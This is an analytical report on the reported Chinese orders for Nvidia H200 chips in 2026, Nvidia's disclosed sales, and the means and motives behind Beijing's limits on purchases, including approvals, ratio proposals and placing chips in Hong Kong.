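Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. The figure, which other outlets soon repeated, came from two unnamed people, and Nvidia did not confirm it when Reuters asked. The sales of licensed Hopper products to China that Nvidia disclosed up to late October 2026 were worth at most about 6% of such orders.

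### What Reuters reported

Reuters spoke to five people, all anonymous because the discussions were private. Two of them gave the order figure and said Nvidia had only 700,000 chips in stock, according to the full Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg, a Canadian business channel. Most of the orders came from large internet companies, which considered the H200 much better than anything else they could get. The story doesn't break the total down by company. The only buyer it names is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and it cites a newspaper for that part.

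About 100,000 of the chips in stock were GH200s, which combine a Hopper AI chip with a general-purpose Nvidia processor called Grace. The other 600,000 or so were ordinary H200s. One source said Nvidia would offer both kinds to Chinese customers.

The stock covered about 35% of the orders, so Nvidia would have needed at least 1.3 million more chips. A third source said Nvidia had asked TSMC to start making them, and that work should begin in the second quarter of 2026. The sources did not know how many chips Nvidia wanted from TSMC. TSMC declined to comment. Nvidia said that it continuously managed its supply chain and that licensed sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers. Two weeks later, BIS made a similar promise a condition of its easier licence review.

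### The price

Nvidia planned to charge around $27,000 per chip, though the price would vary by customer and order size. Two million chips at that price would cost $54 billion. That is a quarter of the $215.9 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the year to 25 January 2026 in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual filing.

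Reuters' sources also gave a price in yuan, about 1.5 million for a module of eight chips. That is about 187,500 yuan per chip, or $26,800 at the exchange rate of the day, which is consistent with the dollar price. The H20 module had cost about 1.2 million yuan, so a buyer would pay about 25% more for roughly six times the processing power. The sources said that internet companies found the price attractive and that it was below the unofficial market price.

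The H200 was less attractive for Nvidia. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Kress told investors that Hopper shipments were "dilutive" to gross margin, meaning they earned less per dollar of sales than Nvidia's other products. Nvidia may have been absorbing some of the 25% tariff, but memory had also become much more expensive by then.

### ByteDance's budget

On the same day as Reuters' story, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if China allowed H200 sales, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025. Reuters converted the sum to $14.29 billion and said it could not immediately verify the report. The American Bazaar reported that the budget was subject to change.

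ByteDance's $14.29 billion budget would buy about 530,000 H200s at $27,000 each, a quarter of the reported orders. The company would probably have bought fewer, because the budget was for all Nvidia chips, not just H200s. Still, if one company could afford that many, several large companies together could have afforded two million.

The Financial Times had reported a much smaller purchase earlier in December. ByteDance expected to buy 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each if the sales went ahead, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*. That comes to about $400 million, less than 2% of the 160 billion yuan it planned to invest in 2026. The two newspapers may have been describing different things, since TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B* calls the 20,000 chips a "preliminary" order, which could have been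 a trial before a larger purchase. But the budget would buy about 26 times as many chips, so estimates of demand depend heavily on what a source counts.

### Interest, orders, payments and deliveries

Press reports often use the word "order" for any stage before delivery. A customer may only have told Nvidia how many chips it would like, which risks nothing. It may have submitted a purchase order, a formal request for a set quantity at a set price, which it may still be able to cancel. Or it may have prepaid, which puts its money at risk. Nvidia records a sale only when it delivers the chips.

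Many of the orders for the two million chips were probably closer to expressions of interest than to firm orders. Earlier in December, Nvidia had told Chinese customers that it planned to add production capacity and would open orders for it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Reuters story on LexisNexis. If Nvidia kept to that plan, customers could not yet have placed formal orders for most of the 1.3 million chips it did not have. One source said, "Nothing is certain until we get the official go-ahead."

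Huang's remark in early January that purchase orders would be the sign of Beijing's approval also suggests that the orders were not yet firm. He called Chinese demand "quite high" but spoke of what it would mean "if" the orders came, as Carroll quotes him. "If" would be an odd word to use if Nvidia already had orders for more than two million chips, though he may only have been avoiding saying that Beijing had approved.

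Chinese demand had also recently disappointed Nvidia. In November 2025, six weeks before Reuters' report, Kress told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" that quarter because of geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Nvidia could then offer China only weaker chips, which officials were discouraging companies from buying. Customers had more reason to want the H200, but they needed the same officials' permission to buy it.

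However, Reuters' sources said that companies had placed orders, and in early January Beijing asked some of them to pause. The request suggests that at least some companies were about to buy.

### Did customers have to pay in advance?

On 8 January Reuters, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that Nvidia was demanding full payment upfront for the H200. Customers could not cancel, get a refund or change the configuration after ordering, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*, which carried the story. In special cases they could offer commercial insurance or assets as security instead of cash. One of the two people said Nvidia had always had rules on advance payment for Chinese customers but had sometimes accepted a deposit. The person said Nvidia had become stricter because nobody knew whether Beijing would let the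 chips in.

Under the reported terms, customers would bear the loss if either the US or Chinese government blocked the H200. Nvidia had a reason to want this, because it had written off billions of dollars when the US government stopped sales of the H20 in 2025.

Nvidia denied the report on 13 January. A spokesperson said the company did not require upfront payment for H200s and "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive", according to Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026). The quoted words alone would not rule out taking payment in advance and returning it if a shipment failed, but they do contradict the claim that customers could not get refunds.

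Nvidia's accounts show that customers had not paid in full for close to two million chips. When a customer pays before delivery, the seller records the money as a liability because it still owes the goods. Nvidia (2026) reported in a quarterly filing that its total liabilities on 25 January, including debts and unpaid bills, were $49.5 billion. Full payment for two million H200s would alone have added $54 billion. Some customers may have paid for smaller quantities, and this figure would not include insurance or other security.

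### What Nvidia disclosed

Nvidia told investors about its H200 revenue but did not confirm the reported orders. In February, Kress said that the company had "yet to generate any revenue" from the small amounts that Washington had licensed, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars*. The Straits Times reported that she said in May there was still no revenue. The first sales appeared in the quarter that ended on 26 July and made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million.

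Including the $2.4 billion for the following quarter, the total up to 25 October was less than $3.3 billion, about 6% of $54 billion. Kress said in November that the company's forecast included no further sales, according to Reuters.

Nvidia reported revenue of $7.9 billion from China, including Hong Kong, for the quarter to 26 July, but H200 sales were at most about a ninth of that. The total covers all products bought by direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, wherever the chips end up.

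The company also left Chinese data-centre chips out of its forecasts in May and August. This is limited evidence against the orders, because even a customer with a firm order could not receive chips without permission from both governments. But on the August call, Kress did discuss orders for another product, saying that every major cloud company had placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. She gave only the share of revenue and the effect on margins for the H200 in China.

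### Why companies might ask for too many

Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. A company that needs 100,000 chips and expects to get half of what it requests will ask for 200,000. If its competitors do the same, total orders will be twice the real need, and a seller who builds enough chips to fill them will be left with half of them unsold.

Customers are more tempted to inflate their orders when they can cancel freely, because a large order then costs them almost nothing. If they must pay in full and cannot get a refund, they will order only what they are willing to keep. The orders for more than two million chips were therefore probably serious if Reuters' sources were right about the disputed payment terms, but companies had much more room to exaggerate if Nvidia's denial was right.

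In December, Chinese buyers had good reason to expect rationing. The Financial Times had reported that Beijing would limit access, Nvidia's stock covered only a third of the orders, and Washington could reverse its policy again. The risk of a reversal encourages stockpiling, where a company wants all the chips it orders but plans to use some of them later. Beijing's request for a pause in January was reportedly meant to prevent stockpiling.

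Some chips may also have been counted twice. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so a company that asked two suppliers for the same chips could have appeared in two orders. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

Some of the demand was real, however. In July two people with direct knowledge of Beijing's plans told The Information that H200 purchases would help make up for a shortage of AI chips in China. But two million in one year would have been a very large purchase. Amazon's cloud business, one of the biggest in the world, agreed in August to install two million more Nvidia chips over about two years, Kress announced on the earnings call.

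### What companies asked the two governments for

Chinese companies seem to have asked Beijing for far fewer chips than they reportedly ordered from Nvidia. In July, Beijing was reportedly considering allowing a total of under 200,000 H200s. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) quotes The Information as saying that this was "less than half what the companies requested early this year". If the total was close to 200,000, the companies must have requested more than about 400,000, but if it was much lower, they could have requested fewer. A little over 400,000 would be about a fifth of the orders Reuters had reported.

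The December figure may still be right. The July report named only Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and the orders may have come from many more companies. Some of the orders may also have been for data centres abroad, and chips used there don't need Chinese import approval. Companies also had reason to order more chips from Nvidia than they asked Beijing to approve. A large order might secure a place in Nvidia's queue, but officials wanted a reason for every foreign chip, and a large request could make a company look unwilling to buy Chinese ones. Some companies may also have heard, before they made their requests, that they should buy H200s only when necessary.

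Requests to Washington were much larger. The House committee's licensing records include applications for more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and are the best documentary evidence that buyers or sellers were considering quantities in the millions. But an application doesn't commit anyone to buy, and applicants who expected BIS to cut their quantities had a reason to request more than they wanted.

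Washington probably would not have licensed two million chips in any case. By July it had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, according to Reuters' *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*. Each licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), though most approvals in the committee's records were for 75,000. At 100,000 each, ten companies could buy a million H200s, half of the reported orders.

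### Did TSMC make the extra chips?

Huang said in early January that Nvidia had "fired up our supply chain" and that "H200s are flowing through the line". Two months later, the Financial Times cited two people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that Nvidia had stopped producing H200s for China and moved its TSMC capacity for them to Vera Rubin, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. Asia Times reported that Nvidia had decided it could not stay in regulatory limbo between the US and Chinese governments.

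On 17 March, less than two weeks after that report, Huang said Nvidia was "restarting our manufacturing" of the H200 because it now had licences for many customers in China. He added that the outlook had been different a couple of weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). His use of the word "restarting" supports the report of a halt.

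It is unclear how many chips TSMC made after that, if any. Nvidia did not need new ones for the $3.3 billion in sales it disclosed. At $27,000 each, that is about 120,000 chips, around a sixth of the 700,000 it reportedly had at the start of the year. New production is still possible, because Nvidia may have sold some of that stock elsewhere.

Nvidia also had little commercial reason to make many more H200s. In August Kress said the company could not make enough chips to meet demand and expected shortages to last at least until early 2028. Nvidia could have used the factory capacity and memory that went into H200s for China to make newer, higher-margin chips for customers who did not need Beijing's permission.

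## Why would Beijing limit chips that its own companies wanted?

Beijing has not publicly explained why it held back a chip that its largest technology companies wanted. The evidence comes from Chinese state newspapers, unnamed sources, American officials and outside analysts. It most strongly suggests that Beijing wanted to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers and avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Worries about stockpiling and security probably played a smaller part. The idea that Beijing was bargaining with Washington rests mostly on analysts' inference.

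### What Chinese officials said

Reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the H200 several times in 2026 and learned little. On 15 January, the day of Nikkei's report, the news agency AFP asked spokesperson Mao Ning about the sales and Washington's 25% charge. She answered only that China had "made clear its position more than once" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2026*, 2026). Two weeks later, AFP asked another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, to confirm that China had approved its first purchases. He referred the question to the "competent authorities" without naming them (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026*, 2026).

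In November a reporter asked Mao about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several H200s despite the American controls. She said she was not aware of the case but that China opposed Washington's "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). On 18 November, after Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, Guo repeated that China had stated its position many times, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026).

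Officials did not acknowledge a Chinese limit or mention self-reliance in any of these answers. The closest they came was in January, when China's embassy in Washington said that China based its development on its own strengths. The ministry had reason to be vague, since it could hardly complain about American chip controls while defending China's own restrictions on the same chips.

State newspapers discussed the question more openly. ETO's review covers commentary in outlets such as People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and Economic Daily, another state paper. These articles show which arguments the authorities were willing to publicise, but not why they adopted the policy.

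### Customers for Chinese chipmakers

The Information wrote in July that Beijing had withheld permission "out of protection for domestic chipmakers". American officials had already given the same explanation. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that the Chinese government was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry" (The Standard, *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*). After meeting Xi Jinping in May, President Trump said China "chose not to" approve purchases because "they want to develop their own" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*).

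These officials deal with Beijing directly, but they also had to explain why a policy they had defended was producing no sales. Some of what they said may have come from the press. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was citing news reports when he said in December that China was "rejecting our chips".

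China's spending plans support the same explanation. That month it was considering incentives worth up to $70 billion for its chipmakers, according to Commersant's *China to limit access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump export approval*, which carries a Bloomberg story.

Economists call the case for protecting new industries from foreign competition the infant-industry argument. A new chipmaker needs sales to pay for research on its next chip. It also needs customers who run its chips on real work and report what fails, so it can improve its software. If companies can choose freely, most will buy Nvidia's better product. That makes sense for each company, but it leaves Chinese chipmakers without the money or experience they need to catch up. Caixin's *Beijing’s H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) describes this danger for the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Moore Threads, which could lose market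 share to the H200 just as they were gaining ground.

Software makes the problem worse. Most AI developers write code for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform. To move to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, they have to adapt the code, test it again and retrain staff. The more CUDA code they write, the harder it is to move later. According to ETO, a People's Daily interview in July 2025 included a warning that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in customers. No company wants to switch first, because the first to switch find most of the faults and later ones benefit from the fixes. A limit on Nvidia chips pushes many companies to switch at about the same time.

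The case for protecting Chinese chipmakers is weaker if they can already sell everything they make. An imported H200 then doesn't take a sale from them, and blocking it leaves China with less computing power. MERICS says Chinese AI chips are not yet plentiful or powerful enough to meet local demand. In a shortage, the case for protection depends more on software and future demand than on lost sales, because imports could keep the best developers writing for CUDA and give chipmakers less reason to invest in future production.

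### The cost to AI developers

Protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition hurts AI companies immediately, while the chipmakers may need years to improve. With fewer good chips, a developer trains its models more slowly, tries fewer ideas and can serve fewer users. Ray Wang, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, estimated that about 60% of China's leading AI models depended on Nvidia hardware, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)*.

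According to MERICS, Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in an interview that importing advanced chips could ease the pressure of demand from AI research. His view carries some weight because the association represents the industry that a limit would protect.

By July, the shortage had reportedly become the reason for letting some chips in. The South China Morning Post article *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, said Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

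### Dependence on Washington

Chinese companies had their own reasons to be wary of Nvidia. According to ETO, Economic Daily argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening of American controls could not restore trust, because companies would still fear interruptions or new scrutiny. That fear was reasonable, since Washington had suddenly stopped H20 sales that April.

A company that has installed H200s can keep using them if Washington stops further sales. But a cutoff would hurt the company if its plans require more H200s or its software runs only on Nvidia chips. Using a few H200s for particular jobs is therefore much less risky than building a whole business around them.

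The main American argument for selling the chips also gave Beijing a reason to limit purchases. Sacks had argued publicly that such exports discouraged Chinese competitors from working harder to catch up with Nvidia, Reuters reported. Some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted China to depend on American chips. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, argued that the United States was selling older chips and withholding its best ones to weaken China's incentive to become self-sufficient, according to ThePrint. *Back to the Future*, a note on the H20 by the research firm Rhodium Group, had already pointed out that keeping China "hooked" on American technology conflicted with Beijing's push for self-reliance.

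### Stockpiling and security

The evidence on stockpiling comes from The Information's unnamed sources. *China asks tech companies to halt orders for Nvidia H200 AI chips* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Beijing paused orders in January to keep control of how many foreign chips entered the country. This explains why officials acted quickly, but not why they wanted a limit.

Security is the only one of these motives that a Chinese agency has stated publicly, and that was about the H20, in the July 2025 summons. The following month, a People's Daily commentary asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof that its chips were safe, according to ETO. The evidence for a security motive is weaker for the H200. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected Beijing to keep the chip away from the military and other sensitive users, and MLex mentioned "heightened security sensitivities" without describing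 its sources.

Security worries explain why Beijing bars some buyers better than they explain why it limits how many chips others can buy. If officials seriously believed that someone could switch off an H200 remotely, they would have had good reason to refuse it to the country's largest internet companies, but those companies were the first to get approval. A limit on numbers would at least reduce the damage from a shutdown.

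### Bargaining with Washington

Analysts including Rhodium Group's Reva Goujon suggested in January that Beijing was holding out for concessions. McGuire told Reuters that Beijing believed it had leverage because the United States was "desperate to sell AI chips to China." Neither Goujon nor McGuire cited a Chinese official or document.

Resentment of the American terms may also have played a part. Experts told the Chinese-language edition of Global Times on 14 January that the attitude behind the terms was unacceptable to China, according to Li and Li in *施加种种限制,暴露“防华”心态 ,美有条件“放行”H200芯片*.

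The bargaining theory is hard to disprove because it can explain opposite actions. Analysts interpreted the severe orders of mid-January as pressure on Washington. When Beijing approved the first purchases two weeks later, Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) described the approval as a sign of improving relations before the same visit.

Trump's visit, planned for April, took place in May and gave the theory little support. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls", according to Bloomberg's *Greer* (2026). World Trade Scanner's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* reports that Trump said afterwards that the H200 had come up and that "something could happen on that". Both statements may be true, because Greer was talking about American controls and Trump about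 Chinese purchases. Greer also seems to have spoken before the summit ended.

Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concludes that easing American controls was no longer one of Beijing's top priorities. It argues that those controls even helped by forcing Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips. Bargaining may have made officials sound harsher in January, but it doesn't explain well why the restrictions outlasted the summit.

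### Did China need the chips?

MERICS analyst Wendy Chang interprets the January approvals as an admission that China's top AI companies still needed Nvidia to keep pace, and calls them "a reality check" for the country's AI chip ambitions. She expects Beijing to keep balancing developing advanced AI against switching to Chinese chips for as long as Washington allows the sales.

The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025), an essay published before those approvals, takes the opposite view. It argues that China "doesn't even want" the chips, that they probably wouldn't fundamentally change China's computing power, and that Beijing gains leverage from the offer anyway. Trivium China is closer to this view than to Chang's. It describes Beijing as "hellbent on technological self-reliance", even where Chinese products are still inferior.

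The National Interest's claim is wrong if "China" includes Alibaba and ByteDance, which clearly wanted H200s. It fits the government better, at least in the spring, when officials were still holding up purchases they had reportedly approved in January. The July plan supported Chang's point that the leading developers needed Nvidia, but its small size suggests that Trivium was right about how much Beijing would sacrifice for self-reliance.

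### Why a limit suited both aims

A ban would protect Chinese chipmakers the most but leave the best AI developers short of training hardware. Open imports would help the developers, but the chipmakers would lose many of their most demanding customers. A limit lets officials give H200s to the companies that would find them hardest to replace and leave the rest of the market to Chinese suppliers. MERICS saw this happening early in the year, when smaller companies with less urgent needs were moving towards Chinese chips.

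Under the compromise, the reported July ceiling was 200,000 chips. At $27,000 each, they would cost $5.4 billion, about half the $10 billion a year that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated Nvidia could earn from the H200 in China, according to Commersant.

Officials can also change a limit as conditions change. The Decoder expected Beijing to watch the progress of Chinese AI models and adjust its limits accordingly. Analysts cited by Feng called the July easing a "middle-ground solution" that would give Chinese chipmakers more time.

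A limit forces officials to judge which companies really need the chips, and the companies have an incentive to exaggerate. It also makes planning difficult, since a company can't design a data centre around chips that may never arrive. MERICS notes that this uncertainty was helping Chinese chipmakers, so Beijing may not have minded it much.

The July plan also suggests that Beijing cared most about training the most advanced AI models. Feng's analysts thought the plan was meant to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck", the shortage of chips for this work. The companies named in the reports, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, all develop such models. They could also justify buying H200s more easily for training because, according to Reuters, the chip had a reputation for being far more efficient at it than Huawei's Ascend 910C.

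In practice this favoured Nvidia for training AI models and Chinese chips for inference, which means running them. If Beijing intended that division, it was willing to accept some dependence on Nvidia to keep its best models competitive, but wanted its own chipmakers to supply the chips for everyday use. Inference is a valuable market to reserve for them because demand grows as more people use AI. However, the evidence for this division is indirect, coming from the choice of buyers and analysts' comments, and a company could still use its H200s for inference after training a model.

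## By what means does Beijing limit chip purchases?

Beijing limits H200 purchases mainly by approving them one at a time and by telling companies privately what it wants. Officials have also discussed a national total, a ratio requirement and limits on how buyers may use the chips. Beijing does not appear to have published any of these rules. Press accounts rely on unnamed sources, and none quotes a Chinese document, though officials may have privately sent companies written notices.

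| Tool | Who applies it | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | NDRC, with the industry and commerce ministries | In use from January 2026 |
| Justification for choosing Nvidia | Officials reviewing the purchase | Discussed in December 2025, part of the July 2026 plan |
| National total | Not named | Discussed in January, planned in July |
| Ratio requirement | Not named | Discussed from December 2025, with one report of use in January |
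| Limits on use | Not named | Proposed in December 2025, part of the July plan |
| Informal instructions | NDRC and MIIT, among others | In use in 2025 and January 2026 |
| Refusal at the border | Customs | In use in January 2026 |
| Keeping chips in Hong Kong | Unnamed regulators | In use by August 2026 |

### Approval of each purchase

Each H200 purchase needs separate approval from the NDRC, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which draws on Financial Times reporting from August. Officials can therefore approve one company's order and refuse another's, reduce the number of chips, or attach conditions.

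At the start of the year, two other ministries, industry and commerce, approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidias H200 chips*. One of Reuters' sources said the NDRC was still deciding what conditions to impose.

These approvals limited purchases almost as much as a refusal would have. A source quoted in *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*, a Reuters story in The Standard, said the licences were too restrictive and customers were not yet turning them into orders. On 29 January, Huang said Nvidia had not been told of any approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

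Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly been ready to order more than 200,000 chips each, according to The Decoder, so those two alone could have used up the roughly 400,000 approved for the first three companies. Officials had not disclosed how they chose the companies or the numbers.

A company also has to justify its request. The January test of "necessary" purchases was vague. Under the slightly more specific July plan, Feng reports, companies would have to explain why they needed Nvidia's product instead of a Chinese one. A company might argue that its training software fails on Huawei's chips or runs far too slowly. Even if officials refused the purchase, they would learn from such answers where Chinese chips fall short.

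### A national total and a ratio requirement

Nikkei's sources expected the rules to cover the total volume of chips Chinese companies bought. Under a national total, officials decide how many chips the country may import, then divide them among companies. Each company's share depends on what its competitors ask for and on whom officials favour. There is no report that Beijing put a final figure into force.

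A ratio requirement sets no fixed ceiling, because a company that buys more Chinese chips may also buy more from Nvidia. In December, regulators considered a version that would have capped a company's Nvidia purchases relative to its "existing and planned" purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. Counting existing purchases would reward companies that had already switched, but including planned purchases would be riskier for Beijing because a company could promise to buy Chinese chips, import its H200s and then change its plans.

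Only MLex has reported that a ratio was in force. Its *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026), published on 29 January, says the first approvals came under a mandate that fixed the ratio between Nvidia's products and Chinese chips at 70:30. The day before, Reuters had described the ratio as something officials had previously discussed, and the day after, it reported that officials were still finalising the conditions. ETO also describes a quota of Chinese chips for each H200 order as an idea Beijing was exploring. MLex may have learned of a condition before Reuters did, or may have mistaken a proposal for a decision. Its report alone does not establish that companies had to meet the ratio.

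### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company wants 50,000 H200s and a Chinese chip has one-sixth of an H200's computing power. That fraction matches the gap between the H200 and the H20, which Huawei's products rivalled by January, according to Reuters.

Suppose Beijing sets a national limit of 200,000 chips and companies request 500,000 in total. If officials cut every request by the same proportion, each company gets 40% of what it requested, so a company that requested 50,000 chips gets 20,000. If all the other companies double their requests, total requests rise to 950,000 and this company gets only about 10,500.

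If Beijing set no national total but required the company to buy one Chinese chip for every H200, the company could buy all 50,000 H200s by also buying 50,000 Chinese chips. Those Chinese chips would add only as much computing power as about 8,300 H200s, so Nvidia would still supply 86% of the company's new computing power.

If the same one-to-one ratio applies to computing power, the company needs six Chinese chips for every H200, or 300,000 in all. If Chinese suppliers can deliver only 60,000, the company can buy at most 10,000 H200s.

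| Invented rule | Chinese chips bought | H200s allowed |
|---|---|---|
| National total of 200,000, with requests for 500,000 | None required | 20,000 |
| One-to-one, measured in chips | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| One-to-one, measured in computing power | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, with only 60,000 Chinese chips available | 60,000 | 10,000 |

A ratio measured in chips is easy to check, but a company could satisfy it by buying the least expensive Chinese chips that qualified and leaving them in a warehouse. A ratio measured in computing power would help Chinese chipmakers more, but it would tie H200 imports to how much those chipmakers could produce. Officials would also have to choose a performance measure, because a chip like the H20, with a slow processor and fast memory, scores badly on calculations per second but much better on memory bandwidth.

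The opening of MLex's story also gives no unit for its 70:30 ratio. To buy 50,000 H200s, the company would need to buy about 21,400 Chinese chips if the ratio applied to the number of chips, or about 128,600 if it applied to computing power. If it applied to spending, the company would have to spend about $580 million on Chinese chips, assuming each H200 cost $27,000.

### The terms reported in July 2026

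The Information reported the most detailed terms on 8 July, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter. The South China Morning Post, citing its own source, also reported that the government would let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of H200s.

Each company would have to apply, stating how many chips it needed and why. Officials had not settled the total for all companies, but it might be below 200,000. The Straits Times, which ran Bloomberg's summary, says a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips.

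The plan also limited how companies could use the chips. They could use H200s only for training and would use Chinese processors for inference, according to Trivium China. The H200s could process only "public data, not sensitive data such as Chinese customer information". Trivium attributes the limit on data to lingering fears about cybersecurity.

Earlier proposals mostly restricted who could use the chip. In December, for example, regulators considered barring it from sensitive sectors such as finance and energy. The July plan would let companies have the chips but restrict the jobs they run on them.

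The two July limits overlap. Chatbots and shopping services have to process customers' questions and personal details, so a ban on customer data would rule out most inference for the public even without a separate rule against it. The ban would also rule out some training: a company could presumably train a language model on public web pages, but not a recommendation system on its Chinese users' viewing or shopping records. This could seriously restrict ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on such systems.

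Officials would find the limit on inference hard to enforce. An operator can switch an H200 from training to inference by loading different software, so inspectors would need a company's records of what it ran. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, a model writes large numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Writing those answers is technically inference, and it can take up much of the computing time.

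It is also unclear how strict the rule was meant to be. The South Korean news site iNews24 says in a subheading that companies would have to use Chinese chips for inference, but in the article it says only that they would have to give them priority. If priority was enough, a company that had run out of Chinese chips could presumably use H200s for inference.

All of this was still a plan in July. Trivium said it would not consider the matter "a done deal" until money and chips changed hands. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China opposed the "politicisation" of technological and economic issues but did not confirm any of the terms. Some chips reached the mainland that summer, but it is unclear whether the buyers had to accept the limits on training and data.

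### The border and Hong Kong

Customs can enforce the other limits by stopping chips that lack approval. In January, it reportedly refused all H200s. Blocking chips at the border works quickly and requires little knowledge of the buyer, but customs can't control how a company uses a chip once it is in the country.

By August Beijing was also limiting where companies could put the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported that regulators wanted each company to keep most of its American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips off the mainland, and were directing buyers to Hong Kong. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border with the mainland.

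Companies on the mainland can still use chips in Hong Kong remotely. This suits training better than inference, because a developer can send its data once and wait weeks for the result, while a customer expects an answer within seconds. Beijing may have wanted to give its AI companies more computing power without letting Nvidia back into mainland data centres, though the reports don't give its reasons.

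Hong Kong has little room for the chips. It has about 581 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need up to 70 megawatts, about an eighth of that capacity. If each of the roughly ten licensed companies put 100,000 chips there, the chips alone would need up to 700 megawatts, more than the territory's total. Cooling and other equipment would add to this, and existing customers presumably already use much of the capacity. Companies wanted the chips but had trouble using them there, which a person familiar with the situation called "a dilemma" in comments to the Financial Times quoted by TechRepublic.

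The location rule could therefore limit purchases even if Beijing approved every application. It also makes the July figure harder to interpret because it is unclear whether chips in Hong Kong would count towards the possible total of 200,000.

### Control without a published rule

Chinese officials often use "window guidance", telling companies informally what to do instead of issuing a rule. In 2025 they used it to steer companies away from Nvidia and towards suppliers such as Huawei, and Tom's Hardware reported in December that any H200 limits would reach companies the same way. Officials met technology companies on 10 December, as Liu reported in *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*, and again in January. Companies take the instructions seriously because they need the government's approval for their purchases, and probably for much else.

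Unwritten limits let Beijing change course quickly. In January officials reportedly asked companies to pause orders, then approved the first purchases within about three weeks, without having to amend a regulation or publicly admit a reversal. Unwritten limits are also harder for other countries to challenge. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid limits on import quantities. China could claim a security exception, but a published quota would give a complainant much clearer evidence.

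This flexibility can be expensive for companies. A data centre for 50,000 H200s needs 35 megawatts for the chips alone, and its owner has to arrange the power, cooling and networking long before the chips arrive. If officials then approve only 10,000 chips, or send them to Hong Kong, much of the money spent on preparation is wasted. The company also has no written rule to cite in an appeal. It may decide that Chinese chips are the safer choice even where the H200 is better, so informal control may have reduced purchases by more than the number of chips officials refused.

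Outsiders can't check whether a limit exists, what it is or whether a company has reached it. For example, they can't tell whether a Chinese limit caused Nvidia's halt in November, which Kress did not explain, as Reuters reported. If each chip sold for $27,000, the $2.4 billion of Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October would be about 89,000 chips, and the previous quarter's smaller sales would add at most 33,000. Those sales would fit under a total limit of 200,000, but Beijing might have settled on a lower figure or stopped giving approvals. Washington or Nvidia might also have decided on the halt.

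## How many H200 chips reached mainland China in 2026?

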